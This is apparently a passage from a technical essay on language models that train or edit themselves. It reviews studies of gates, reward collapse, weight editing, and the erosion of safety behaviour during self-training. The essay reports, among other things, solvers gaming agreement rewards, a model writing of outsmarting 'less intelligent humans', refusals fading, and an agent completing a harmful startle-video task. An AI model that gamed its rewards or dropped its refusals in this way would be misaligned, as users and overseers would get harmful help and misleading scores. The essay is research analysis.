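AZR and R-Zero generate tasks, but people set the training recipe. In SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT presented in 2025, the model also writes material for its own updates. According to *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* in The Brighter Side of News, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which contains new training data and sometimes settings such as the step size or number of steps. For a passage about a historic city, the data might be short statements about its location, age and cultural role.

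In the inner loop, a training program then fine-tunes the model on these notes, using an adapter, and tests it with questions about the passage, which it can no longer see. In the outer loop, the model writes several sets of notes, called self-edits, and the program keeps those that led to better answers. The model then trains on the successful ones to get better at writing useful notes.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. Without notes, the model answered about 33 percent of the questions correctly, and training on the original passages barely helped. After two rounds of the outer loop, training on notes the model had written raised the score to 47 percent. The model evidently learned the facts more easily once it had restated them in several ways.

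SEAL takes a lot of computation to learn a passage, because judging each candidate note requires a small training run and a test. It also needs outside material. The model wrote its own study notes, but the passages and questions came from an existing collection.

### Editing the weights directly

SEAL, like every loop described so far, uses gradients to determine how the weights change. In November 2026, two projects instead had a language model write the new weights itself.

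Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, access to the weights of the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. According to ITHome's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra could inspect and change the weights with Python and run the small model up to 50 times on practice problems. The small model tended to repeat itself, and 85 of its first 96 answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

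Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Two layers were adding too much in this direction, so Astra reduced their contribution by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the total. Scores rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent on MATH-500 and from 13.8 to 67.1 percent on GSM8K. The share of unfinished answers on the mathematics tests fell from 93 to 33.1 percent. Inc. Russia reported that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

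A sixfold improvement from such a small change is remarkable, but the model already had most of the ability. When Astra edited Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that seldom repeats itself, the MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent. The MIT team concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle but may not create abilities that a model lacks. The experiment also wasn't private in the sense used here, because Astra is a closed model that runs on its provider's servers.

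In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the stronger editor and gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, access to its own weights. The model could write Python code and request up to 20 runs of itself, either to attempt practice problems or to read its hidden states. The software blocked gradients and ordinary training. People supplied 3,000 practice math problems, and a program graded the answers.

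This model also tended to run out of tokens. In the opening test of one session, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 80.5 percent of its answers were unfinished, but 96 percent of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers and calculated the direction, u, in which they differed. It then weakened that direction in two matrices of layer 8:

new W = W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

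This removes 5 percent of the matrix's output along u. The change has the same form as a rank-1 adapter, but the model calculated it from measurements instead of learning it from rewards. Edits to later layers had mostly made the model worse, and it dropped them after testing. On 490 new problems, with a longer token limit, the 5 percent reduction raised accuracy from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

Fan and colleagues then added a check in which the software tested each edit on 256 practice problems that the session could not otherwise use. After the test, the model decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. It withdrew in five of eight sessions, and the table shows the three edits it submitted.

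| Session | Change | Gain in the check | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in seven layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Suppressed one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the same timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The best edit raised accuracy to 63.8 percent. The share of unfinished answers fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, so much of the gain probably came from the model finishing more of its answers, as at MIT. The check predicted the size of the benefit poorly, giving the best and worst of the three edits the same score, perhaps because it allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer while the final test allowed 16,384.

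According to the paper's abstract, the model's accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions. This is true of the sequence, in which each submitted edit replaced the one before. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains are not stacked, as the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes. The rise also depends on the order of the sessions, which differed only in their random seeds. If session 8 had come before session 2, session 2's edit would have lowered accuracy from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. The experiment shows that the model can sometimes find a useful edit, but not that an edited model can find the next one, as a continuing loop would require.

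In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues tested whether the model could find a known fault. They made a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model, working on the copy, found that one weight in layer 30 was 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix. It limited the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, and accuracy recovered to 33.0 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the undamaged model. Limiting them only in the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55.0 percent. The 20-matrix repair also helped with images, which the model had not used in its tests.

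Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The 2B model made no edits. The 4B and 9B models changed their weights at random, and accuracy fell to zero. The 4B model withdrew its edits at the end, but the 9B model submitted one that left it unable to solve any of the new problems. Each smaller model had only one full session on its own weights, so the evidence that this ability depends on size is suggestive at best. The sessions do show that a model with write access to its weights can easily destroy its own abilities, and that its own judgement may not prevent this.

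People supplied the problems in both SEAL and this experiment, so neither is a self-training loop as defined here, but a loop could use either method to write its results into the model's weights. Direct editing needs less memory than full retraining because the GPU only has to run the model. For 27 billion weights, direct editing takes 54 GB at 16 bits plus working memory, while full training with Adam takes 432 GB. Each of the eight sessions was limited to three hours, and the sessions that produced the largest gains used a single GPU. At 16 bits, that GPU needs more memory than the usual consumer cards have.

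### What has run on one machine

The hardware that these projects report varies enormously.

| Project | Model | Hardware | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Kombat | 50M game player | One workstation | Continuous self-play with an adapter |
| Character counting | 1.7B | One card, about two hours | Reinforcement learning on a chosen skill |
| Self-rewriting | 27B | One GPU, up to three hours per session | Direct edits, without training |
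| AZR | 7B | Four A800s, about 60 hours | A complete loop with self-written tasks |
| Self-Challenging agents | 8B | Eight A100s, 35 to 59 hours per environment | One round of self-written tasks |
| ai-trains-ai | 35B, training 0.6B and 1.7B | Managed service and rented GPUs | Nested training loops |
| Bug planting and repair | 32B | 512 H100s | A complete loop on real software |

None of the single-machine projects in the table trains a language model on practice tasks it writes itself. Based on the arithmetic, such a loop seems possible on one consumer card with a 7B model and an adapter, and would probably take two or three weeks. This estimate is especially uncertain for adapters, because AZR retrained all its weights.

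A smaller model with 1.5B parameters, the size that Tool-R0 used, needs about a fifth as much computing, so an AZR-style run would take three or four days on the same card. Full retraining, without an adapter, would need 24 GB before counting rollouts, which a 32 GB card could hold. Starting with a smaller model therefore avoids most of the hardware problem, but that model is initially worse at writing good tasks and judging its own answers.

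## Why gains level off, and what sets the ceiling

Most self-training loops make their largest gains in the first few rounds. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) followed two Qwen2.5-Math models that trained repeatedly on their own pseudo-labels. By the third iteration, the 1.5B model's score on mathematics tests had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the 7B model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further iterations added little or lowered the score. R-Zero also peaked in its third iteration. J-Zero is unusual in that it improved steadily for ten rounds.

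Gains may level off because the tasks have become useless or the rewards are wrong, and a better design could fix either problem. But if training only makes a model more reliable at things its base model could already do, the gains must end even when the tasks and rewards are sound.

### What happens without a data gate

Researchers often respond to a collapsing loop by redesigning its reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the data gate, which filters the tasks that enter training, matters more. In its loop, which is like AZR's, Qwen3-4B-Base writes short Python programs and predicts their output. The gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, anything the software can read as a task enters training.

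They also varied the rewards. The solver earned points either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with the rest of its 16 attempts, whether or not they were correct. The proposer earned more for tasks the solver failed. The reference answer was either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

The runs were repeated in a made-up language to rule out quirks of Python. The language has 15 operators, and every valid expression in it gives exactly one whole number. The table shows percent accuracy on test tasks.

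| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14 | 53 |
| True output | True output | On | 71 | 61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
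| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

Performance improved in every run with the gate, and every Python run without it collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable under any reward they tried, though they tested only three of the four combinations with the gate on.

The solvers rewarded for agreement converged on giving the same answer in all 16 attempts, and within about 200 steps their average reward was close to 1 while their true accuracy was close to 0. The solvers with true rewards failed for another reason. Their training pool filled with Python programs whose output can change from run to run, for example because it depends on the order in which Python stores a set. The stored answers for these programs were partly arbitrary, so matching them taught the model nothing. The made-up language has no such programs, which explains why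 solvers with true rewards stayed near their starting score there.

Even the runs that rewarded agreement had an outside check, because the gate runs every program in Python to determine which tasks are sound. These runs therefore don't show that a loop can work without one.

### How true answers can speed up a collapse

With the gate off and a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python loop collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation runs roughly as follows:

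1. A proposer scored against true outputs concentrates on clean programs with a definite result.
2. On clean programs, the solver's attempts settle easily on a single answer.
3. The reward for agreement strengthens whichever answer is most common, right or wrong.
4. Once all 16 attempts agree, nothing pushes the solver back towards correct answers.

The true outputs make the tasks cleaner, but the solver's reward doesn't use them, so they can't correct the solver's answers. With the gate on, training with the same two rewards reached 67 percent.

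I would not rest much on the paradox itself.

Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. In the made-up language, the loop with the true-output proposer ended higher, at 38 percent compared with 18. Pu and colleagues also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which seems to conflict with the idea that clean tasks speed it up. The runs do show that adding true answers to one part of a loop does not necessarily protect another part.

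### A gate that leaks

In a further set of Python runs, Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of the failed programs through. With 5 percent let through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent with 20 percent let through, but only 0.4 percent with 40 percent let through.

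Even this collapse did not show in the average over several kinds of test, which was 32.9 percent at the 40 percent leak, slightly above its starting value of 31.3 percent. Someone who checked an unattended run only by its average score would have missed the collapse.

A perfect gate prevents collapse but doesn't keep the loop improving. In the run with true rewards for both roles, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly while it reused old tasks, and stopped improving around step 440. Late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1 percent of new proposals entered the pool, mainly because so few were still at a useful difficulty. Loosening the gate to let in more tasks lowered the score. A run that switched to a 5 percent leak after 150 steps scored 48.1 percent at step 500, versus 68.6 percent with the strict gate.

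### Broken questions and repeated questions

R-Zero can't check its questions by running them through an interpreter, so its gate keeps those on which the solver's answers partly agree. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this lets in many invalid questions, meaning those with missing conditions or contradictions. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, examined 200 questions from each of five rounds, and the share of valid ones fell from 76.5 to 39.5 percent. Among the questions that passed the gate in round five, only 27.6 percent were valid. A question with a missing condition probably draws scattered answers, and the gate can't distinguish it from a suitably hard one.

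To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained the same 4B model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original included 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol repaired for the second version. The model averaged 46.54 on mathematics tests after training on the original set and 49.91 after training on the repaired one. The stronger model may have improved the questions in other ways too, but a difference of 3.4 points is large for these loops.

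The questions also became repetitive. In a sample from round five, three types of problem made up 59.5 percent of the questions. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but it split the most common type into 22 groups, so each variant received only a small penalty.

Li and colleagues built the R-Quest loop to deal with both problems. Its solver first learns from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed. The loop rejects a question if at least five of nine answers are "INVALID". A frozen copy of the base model then compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the proposer gets no reward if any of them is essentially the same problem. A question has a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of passing this comparison if 10 percent of the batch shares its type, and a 6 percent chance if 30 percent does.

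Over ten rounds, R-Zero fell to 34.60, far below the base model's 46.17, while R-Quest finished at its highest score, 51.92. R-Quest avoided the decline, but this is weaker evidence that it would keep improving, because it had already reached 51.64 within the first five rounds.

### When the proposer and the solver stop helping each other

Generated tasks can get worse even when the verifier is nearly perfect. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. When its reward depended only on difficulty, the proposer eventually began to write theorems with long, tangled conclusions. More than 80 percent of them ended in several alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10 percent of the problems the model was meant to solve. The solver could prove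 many of these theorems, but practicing on them didn't help it solve its target problems.

The solver can also cause a stall. Under one common training method, its attempts at a given problem became almost identical, so it tended to succeed every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

### The gap between checking and solving

A loop without an outside verifier depends on the model being better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues named this difference the generation-verification gap in 2024, according to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

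Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and its own check accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The model then trains on 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 67 percent of its training answers are correct, 27 points above its own accuracy. Once the model gets 80 questions right, the same check accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 92 percent are correct. The gap has shrunk to 12 points, although the check accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. If the check accepts the model's remaining mistakes as often as it accepts right answers, the training answers are no more accurate than the model already is.

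Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product can be extremely slow. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SPICE, argue that loops depend on this kind of asymmetry. It is large in mathematics and small in a task like correcting grammar.

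*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests the limit with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Models trained on their own judgements improved, then levelled off below models trained on the true solutions. Gemma 12B, which criticised and revised its answers over several turns, almost matched the results of training on the true solutions.

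### How much is left to learn

Liu and colleagues give a more general account of why loops stall. A loop can always produce more data, but it improves only if the data hold learnable information, the patterns that a model of limited size can pick up and reuse in the computing time it has. A thousand copies of "2 + 2 = 4" contain almost none. A thousand random digits contain none either, however hard they are to predict. To measure it, they look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data:

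total description = length of the model + length of the data once the model is known

The first term stands for learnable structure and the second for what still looks random. A larger model, or one with more time to reason, may find structure in data that looks random to a smaller one.

They propose three remedies:

- Pass the solver's progress back to the proposer and the verifier, so that tasks and checks keep pace with it.
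- Let the model grow, by adding weights or by giving it more time to reason.
- Have the proposer seek out new material that suits the solver's current weaknesses, since a fixed collection eventually becomes familiar.

These are proposals, and Liu and colleagues did not build a loop that combines them. Their small experiments with AZR's tasks support their account of the problem more than their proposed fixes. Over repeated rounds, the amount of learnable information rose and fell instead of growing, while the solver got worse. The researchers also caution that the measure is new and that a pattern can be learnable without being useful.

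Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure that a loop can calculate as it runs. After each round, they fit a small model with 160 million weights to that round's questions and answers. They then check how well it predicts the next round, using the negative log-likelihood, which is high when text is unexpected:

information gain = average negative log-likelihood of the new round − that of the previous round

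In a simple example, a loop writes only geometry and algebra questions. The previous round was 80 percent geometry and 20 percent algebra, and the small model has learned exactly these proportions. Its loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 on a geometry question and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 on an algebra question, so its average loss on the previous round is 0.50. If the new round is split evenly, the average rises to 0.92, a gain of 0.42. If the following round is also split evenly, a model fitted to the even split has the same average loss on both rounds, so the gain is zero. If the new round had instead narrowed to 95 percent geometry, the average would have fallen to 0.29, a gain of −0.21.

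The example also exposes a weakness in the measure. Gibberish would be hard to predict under any fitted model, so a round full of broken questions could register as a large gain. The measure doesn't capture what is "learnable" because it can't separate new structure from new noise, which the definition from Liu and colleagues tries to do.

The gain still worked well as a warning. Wang and colleagues reran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked at 43.0 percent. By round 15, accuracy had fallen to 28.9 percent. Four better-known signals, including the variety of the model's wording and the spread of its rewards, gave no clear warning. The paper dates the decline from round 9, but its table shows accuracy almost five points below the peak by round 8.

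Across six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised the average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 percent, within a percentage point of the best checkpoint. This rule doesn't require anyone to supply test questions, so it would suit an unattended run.

### Whether a closed loop can add anything

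Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a closed loop can't create information about a skill. In their notation, I(weights; skill) is the mutual information between the two, meaning how much the weights reveal about the skill. If everything in a round comes from the current weights and random sampling, then:

I(next weights; skill) ≤ I(current weights; skill)

The proof is sound but more limited than it seems. Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. The rules of chess already determine the best move in any position, yet AlphaZero had to train through self-play to find good ones. Liu and colleagues similarly explain progress in self-play as computation that turns existing information into a form the model can learn. The proof also doesn't cover AZR, because Python's outputs come from outside the model's weights.

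Information can be lost, though. Model collapse is the decline that occurs when successive models train on text from earlier ones, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes it as a limit on self-improvement separate from bad feedback. Suppose 1 percent of a model's solutions use a rare method. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the solutions in a sample of 100 use it, and a model trained only on that sample would have no example of the method. Mixing in human-written data can stabilise the process.

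In R-Zero's long run, the average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4 between rounds 4 and 15.

### Better odds or new ability

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now gets right at the first attempt what it used to get right occasionally. Researchers separate these with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

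1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In this invented example, training helps with one problem and ruins another:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

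In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. (This team is separate from the Dr. Zero team but includes Andrew Zhao, the first author of the AZR paper.) They compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems from people. The trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32B base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

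Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions on one test. For 24 of the 25 questions that the base model solved only rarely, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

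One reason gains level off is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) overcame this in three rounds of training. In each round, they picked about 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

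This is more consistent with the earlier finding than it first appears, because the new solutions came from a teacher. Cai and colleagues also cite research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended a model's range, so short training runs may partly explain the limit.

The theorem-proving loop is the best evidence that self-written tasks can add ability. Bailey and colleagues identified 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million attempts, or about 1,200 per problem. Their loop eventually proved almost 10 percent of these, though by then it had generated twice as many attempts, some of them on its own practice theorems. Lean rules out lucky guesses. The loop also beat repeated sampling from the starting model, a comparison close to a pass@k test with a very large k.

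### What random rewards can do

First-attempt scores can rise even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the scores of some Qwen models. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the training must have brought out something the models already had. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up in which corrupted rewards activated memorised shortcuts.

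This complicates research on self-training loops, which relies heavily on Qwen. A rise in a Qwen model's score after training doesn't show that the self-written tasks, or the rewards for solving them, caused it. A control run with the same tasks but random rewards would help identify the cause, as would more tests on other model families such as Llama, where AZR and R-Zero both produced smaller gains.

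Some results are hard to explain this way. The runs by Pu and colleagues all used the same Qwen model, and whether it improved or collapsed depended on the gate. The model also improved in a made-up language that it can't have memorised. R-Quest gained slightly more on OctoThinker-3B, a Llama-based model, than on Qwen (5.79 points against 5.47). But OctoThinker had already been given extra training to make it respond better to reinforcement learning, so the starting model matters there too.

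### What has kept loops improving

Larger models tend to keep improving for longer, as they did in R-Zero, but a newer base model can matter more than a larger one. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, tasks written by Qwen3 4B held more learnable information than tasks written by the older Qwen2.5 14B. Someone running a loop at home could restart it from each new open-weight release, although much of the progress would then come from the company that trained the new model.

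Outside material also helps, as it did in SPICE. When Wang and colleagues stopped their loop at the warning and continued training on outside problems similar to those the model was getting wrong, its mathematics average rose from 53.55 to 55.67. A verifier that keeps learning helps too. R-Quest scored 51.64 when its judge of question validity improved along with the solver, and 49.93 when the judge was frozen.

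The longest sustained run found is the theorem-proving loop by Bailey and colleagues, which went through its target problems more than 230 times and generated over 6 billion tokens. For each unsolved theorem, the proposer writes an easier, related one. The solver attempts both eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. A frozen copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and how clearly stated the new theorem is:

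proposer's reward = (1 − share of attempts that succeed) × Guide's score

The reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent of the batch. After about 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more of the target problems than a 671B model from the same family solved with four attempts per problem.

People and stronger models did a good deal to make this possible. The 3,323 target problems came from an existing collection, and an OpenAI model had removed those impossible to prove. Another wrote 2,048 examples to teach the Guide its format. Before the longest run, Bailey and colleagues also read the generated theorems during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they found a flaw.

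The Guide contributed fairly little. Judging by the shape of the learning curve, the loop would eventually solve an estimated 67.1 percent of its targets with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it, and these estimates vary by about 1.1 points. So even the longest run appears to be heading for a ceiling at about two thirds of the problems. The run's computing needs are within a private user's reach. On the consumer card assumed earlier, a 7B model could generate 6 billion tokens in about 24 days, not counting the time for training and checking proofs.

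## What self-training does to a model's safety behaviour

Zhao and colleagues noticed an "uh-oh moment" at step 132 of training Llama-3.1-8B with AZR. While planning a new Python task for the solver, the model wrote that the function should be ludicrously convoluted and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

Zhao and colleagues described the passage as potentially unsafe and concluded that a loop that uses no human data may still need human oversight. They mention several worrying passages from this model but print only one. They don't report how often such passages appeared, or whether the model also wrote them before self-training. By step 132 the run had trained on about 50,000 responses, so a handful of strange ones would be a tiny share.

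A stray sentence like this is weak evidence of a goal. The prompt asked for a program whose output would be hard to work out and called the task an IQ test for a "test subject", so talk of outsmarting people is close to a melodramatic restatement of the assignment. The model's reasoning was also muddled. In another printed example, it misreads a variable containing "code" as "codecandide" and reaches the right answer by steps that make little sense. Better evidence of a goal would be behaviour that consistently pursued the same outcome under different prompts and despite obstacles, and Zhao and colleagues report no such behaviour.

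### Refusals before and after training

A more informative test is to give a model the same harmful requests before and after self-training and count the safe responses. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with four of the models that the Absolute Zero team released. They use "misevolution" to mean harmful change caused by an agent's self-improvement.

HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench more than 21,000. RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious code, which only the coder models received. The table shows the percentage of safe responses or, for RedCode-Gen, the percentage of refusals.

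| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen scores fell. A few of the drops could be due to chance, such as the general 7B model's on HarmBench, where it gave 18 fewer safe responses out of 400. SALAD-Bench is large enough to rule out chance, and scores on it fell by 5.7 to 9.4 points. Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps, testing them every ten. The HarmBench scores fell gradually.

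The most alarming result seems to be on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and only one afterwards. Any attempt at code counts as a failure to refuse, even if the code is irrelevant, so the other 159 responses were not necessarily working malware. AZR gives its lowest reward to responses that lack a properly formatted answer, which probably taught the model to attempt an answer instead of refusing.

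The other scores also depend on both a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests and its competence. A response can count as safe because it is useless, and on HEx-PHI only the worst of five grades counted as unsafe. If training makes a model better at following instructions, more of its harmful responses become usable and its safety score falls, even if it complies no more often than before.

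These four models also had relatively little safety behaviour to lose. They were base models, without the later training that teaches a chat model to refuse, and they already gave unsafe responses to about a third of the HarmBench requests. They did have some ability to refuse. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports evidence that, before any safety training, base models contain working refusal circuits, which are groups of internal components that together produce refusals.

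### Chat models lose more

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started from models that had been through safety training. They trained three small chat models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, another self-training method based on GRPO, and tracked how often the models refused 520 harmful requests. The refusal rates began at 96 to 99 percent, fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, and levelled off at around 70 to 75 percent. The pattern was similar under both methods. The exact figures are for EVOL-RL:

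| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

In a run of 5,000 steps, the Gemma model's refusal rate fell to 61.2 percent. The decline slowed during the run but did not reverse.

Liu, Fu and Ho call this an inherent risk of unconstrained self-training, which is a broad conclusion to draw from three small models and two methods. Their exact numbers also need some caution, because the paper gives the same final score, 69.85 percent, for the Qwen model and a larger Gemma model. Still, Shao and colleagues also found losses in safety. Their base models lost 4.5 to 7.8 points on HarmBench, much less than the models in Liu, Fu and Ho's study. One would expect this difference if self-training wears away safety training, although the two studies used different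 requests.

### An agent that stopped avoiding phishing sites

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It started as UI-TARS-7B-DPO, an open-weight model built for such work. During self-training, another component gave it exploration tasks that became harder as it improved.

On 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for agents that use computers, the original model completed the unsafe action 39.5 percent of the time and the trained model 55.3 percent. The rate rose in eight of the ten categories, most of all for phishing websites, where it went from 18.2 to 71.4 percent. For CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, the rate fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent. The figures for individual categories are rough because each has only about 14 cases.

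SEAgent had also become much better at ordinary computer work, with its average success rate across five desktop programs rising from about 11 to 35 percent. An agent that can finish more tasks will finish more harmful ones, but skill does not seem to explain the whole change. Shao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, and the rate of unsafe intent also rose in most categories.

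In one case, a user asked the model to add a horrific picture and the caption "You're not watching alone" to a normal video to startle people on social media. The original model refused, but the trained model opened an image editor, typed the caption, saved the file and reported that it had finished.

AgentGen, an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, generates environments and trains on planning tasks in them. After training, it scored lower on a benchmark of 2,000 agent safety tests.

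### Less caution without any training

Shao and colleagues found in three further sets of experiments that agents can become less safe even while their weights stay fixed. A 480-billion-parameter Qwen coding model refused 99.4 percent of the RedCode-Gen requests at first, but only 54.4 percent when its prompt included strategies and memories from past software tasks. A customer service agent began to favour refunds after it received a high rating for an unjustified one. When agents wrote and reused their own tools, 65.5 percent of the tests had unsafe outcomes, and even the best model rejected only 7.3 percent of outside tools that contained hidden malicious code. In the last experiment, a program searched for the workflow that performed best on coding problems. The workflow it selected generated three answers and combined them, and refusals of malicious-code requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6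 percent.

A different group, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), studied memory more closely in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They had seven models collect notes from harmless web and household tasks, then tested the models on harmful tasks with the three most relevant notes in the prompt. All seven complied more often on all three benchmarks. On harmful browser tasks, compliance rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o, from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 65 to 77 percent for Qwen3-8B.

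In a second experiment, GPT-4o collected notes as it worked and complied with 51 percent of the harmful browser tasks. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length, it complied with 38 percent, almost the same as at the start, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase. Adding more notes made the agent less safe, even though each note was harmless.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues then read cases where an agent had gone from safe to unsafe behaviour. In most, the notes described how to carry out a task but not when to stop. Some described actions that are harmless in one place and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire. But in 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so actions that had failed before now worked. That part of the decline in safety reflects greater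 competence, as with SEAgent.

Agents in real use will also meet harmful requests, so the researchers added notes from 50 such requests. Notes about refusing largely prevented the rise in harmful compliance, even when the agent also had notes about carrying out harmful tasks. However, the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it began refusing some of them.

### Why the refusals fade

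A self-training loop could weaken refusals because any further training can overwrite them. The reward might also teach the model to always finish a task, since a loop like AZR never rewards declining one. Or the tasks the model writes might drift towards material that makes harmful requests look ordinary.

Shao and colleagues found no sign of the last of these in AZR's practice data, which consisted of harmless coding tasks. They also trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the solutions to problems that the 7B coder model had solved correctly during self-play. This copy received no rewards, but its HarmBench score still fell from 70.5 to 52.3 percent. The model trained by the loop scored 63.5 percent.

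They suggest that optimisation pressure is the main cause. The result points more specifically to forgetting, because the model lost more of its caution without a reward than with one. It also fits earlier work by Qi and colleagues, cited by Shao and colleagues, which showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a chat model's refusals. But the copy still trained only on examples of finishing a task, and the comparison didn't control for how much each method had changed the weights.

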